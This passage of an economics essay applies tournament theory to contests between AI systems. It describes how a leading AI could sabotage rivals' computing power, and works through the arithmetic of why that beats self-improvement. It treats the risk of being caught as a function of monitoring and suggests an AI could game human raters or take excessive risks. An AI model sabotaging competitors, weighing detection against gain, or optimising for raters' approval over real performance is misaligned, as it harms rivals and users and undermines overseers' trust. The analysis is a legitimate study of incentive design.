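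In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) concluded that firms that pay workers relative to their colleagues should make that pay somewhat more equal to reduce uncooperative behaviour. Later evidence fits his theory. In a laboratory experiment with three-person contests, a larger gap between prizes increased both effort and sabotage. Drago and Garvey's 1998 survey of Australian manufacturing found that workers were less willing to help one another when they had more to gain from promotion.

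A leading AI may be more tempted to sabotage its rivals than to improve itself further. In a single match, halving the opponent's computing power raises the AI's chance of winning as much as doubling its own. An AI with 16 units would need 16 more to double its power, but it could halve a one-unit opponent's power by disabling half a unit. Halving the power of all seven opponents in the knockout would mean disabling three and a half units. The risk of being caught and punished may outweigh the gain, so the temptation depends on how well the organisers watch the contest. Improvement also makes an AI a more attractive target, since saboteurs mostly aim at the ablest contestant.

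When customers or judges decide the ranking, a contestant can also try to make its work look better without improving it. An AI agent that depends on public ratings could gain more from learning what raters like than from doing the job well.

Taking bigger risks is another substitute for skill. In the golf example, a player who was eight strokes worse than her opponent won 16 per cent of the time when the difference in luck had a standard deviation of 8 strokes. If she played boldly enough to raise that standard deviation to 16, she would win 31 per cent of the time. She would have to improve by four strokes to do as well without the extra risk. An AI that is behind may be able to make bolder bids or more extreme forecasts without using the extra computing power that better thinking requires.

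In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) studied a contest in which players choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. In the only equilibrium, they take too much risk and make little effort. The golf example suggests that the two go together because each stroke of advantage adds less to the chance of winning when evenly matched players take more risk.

As real-world examples, Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) mention investment banks and mutual funds that take excessive risks to get onto year-end lists of top performers, and sports clubs that nearly go bankrupt trying to win. Hvide found that a contest could encourage effort and discourage risk by giving the highest prize to the contestant with the most moderate output. That might work for fund managers, but someone who needs the lowest price or the strongest program could hardly pick a winner that way.
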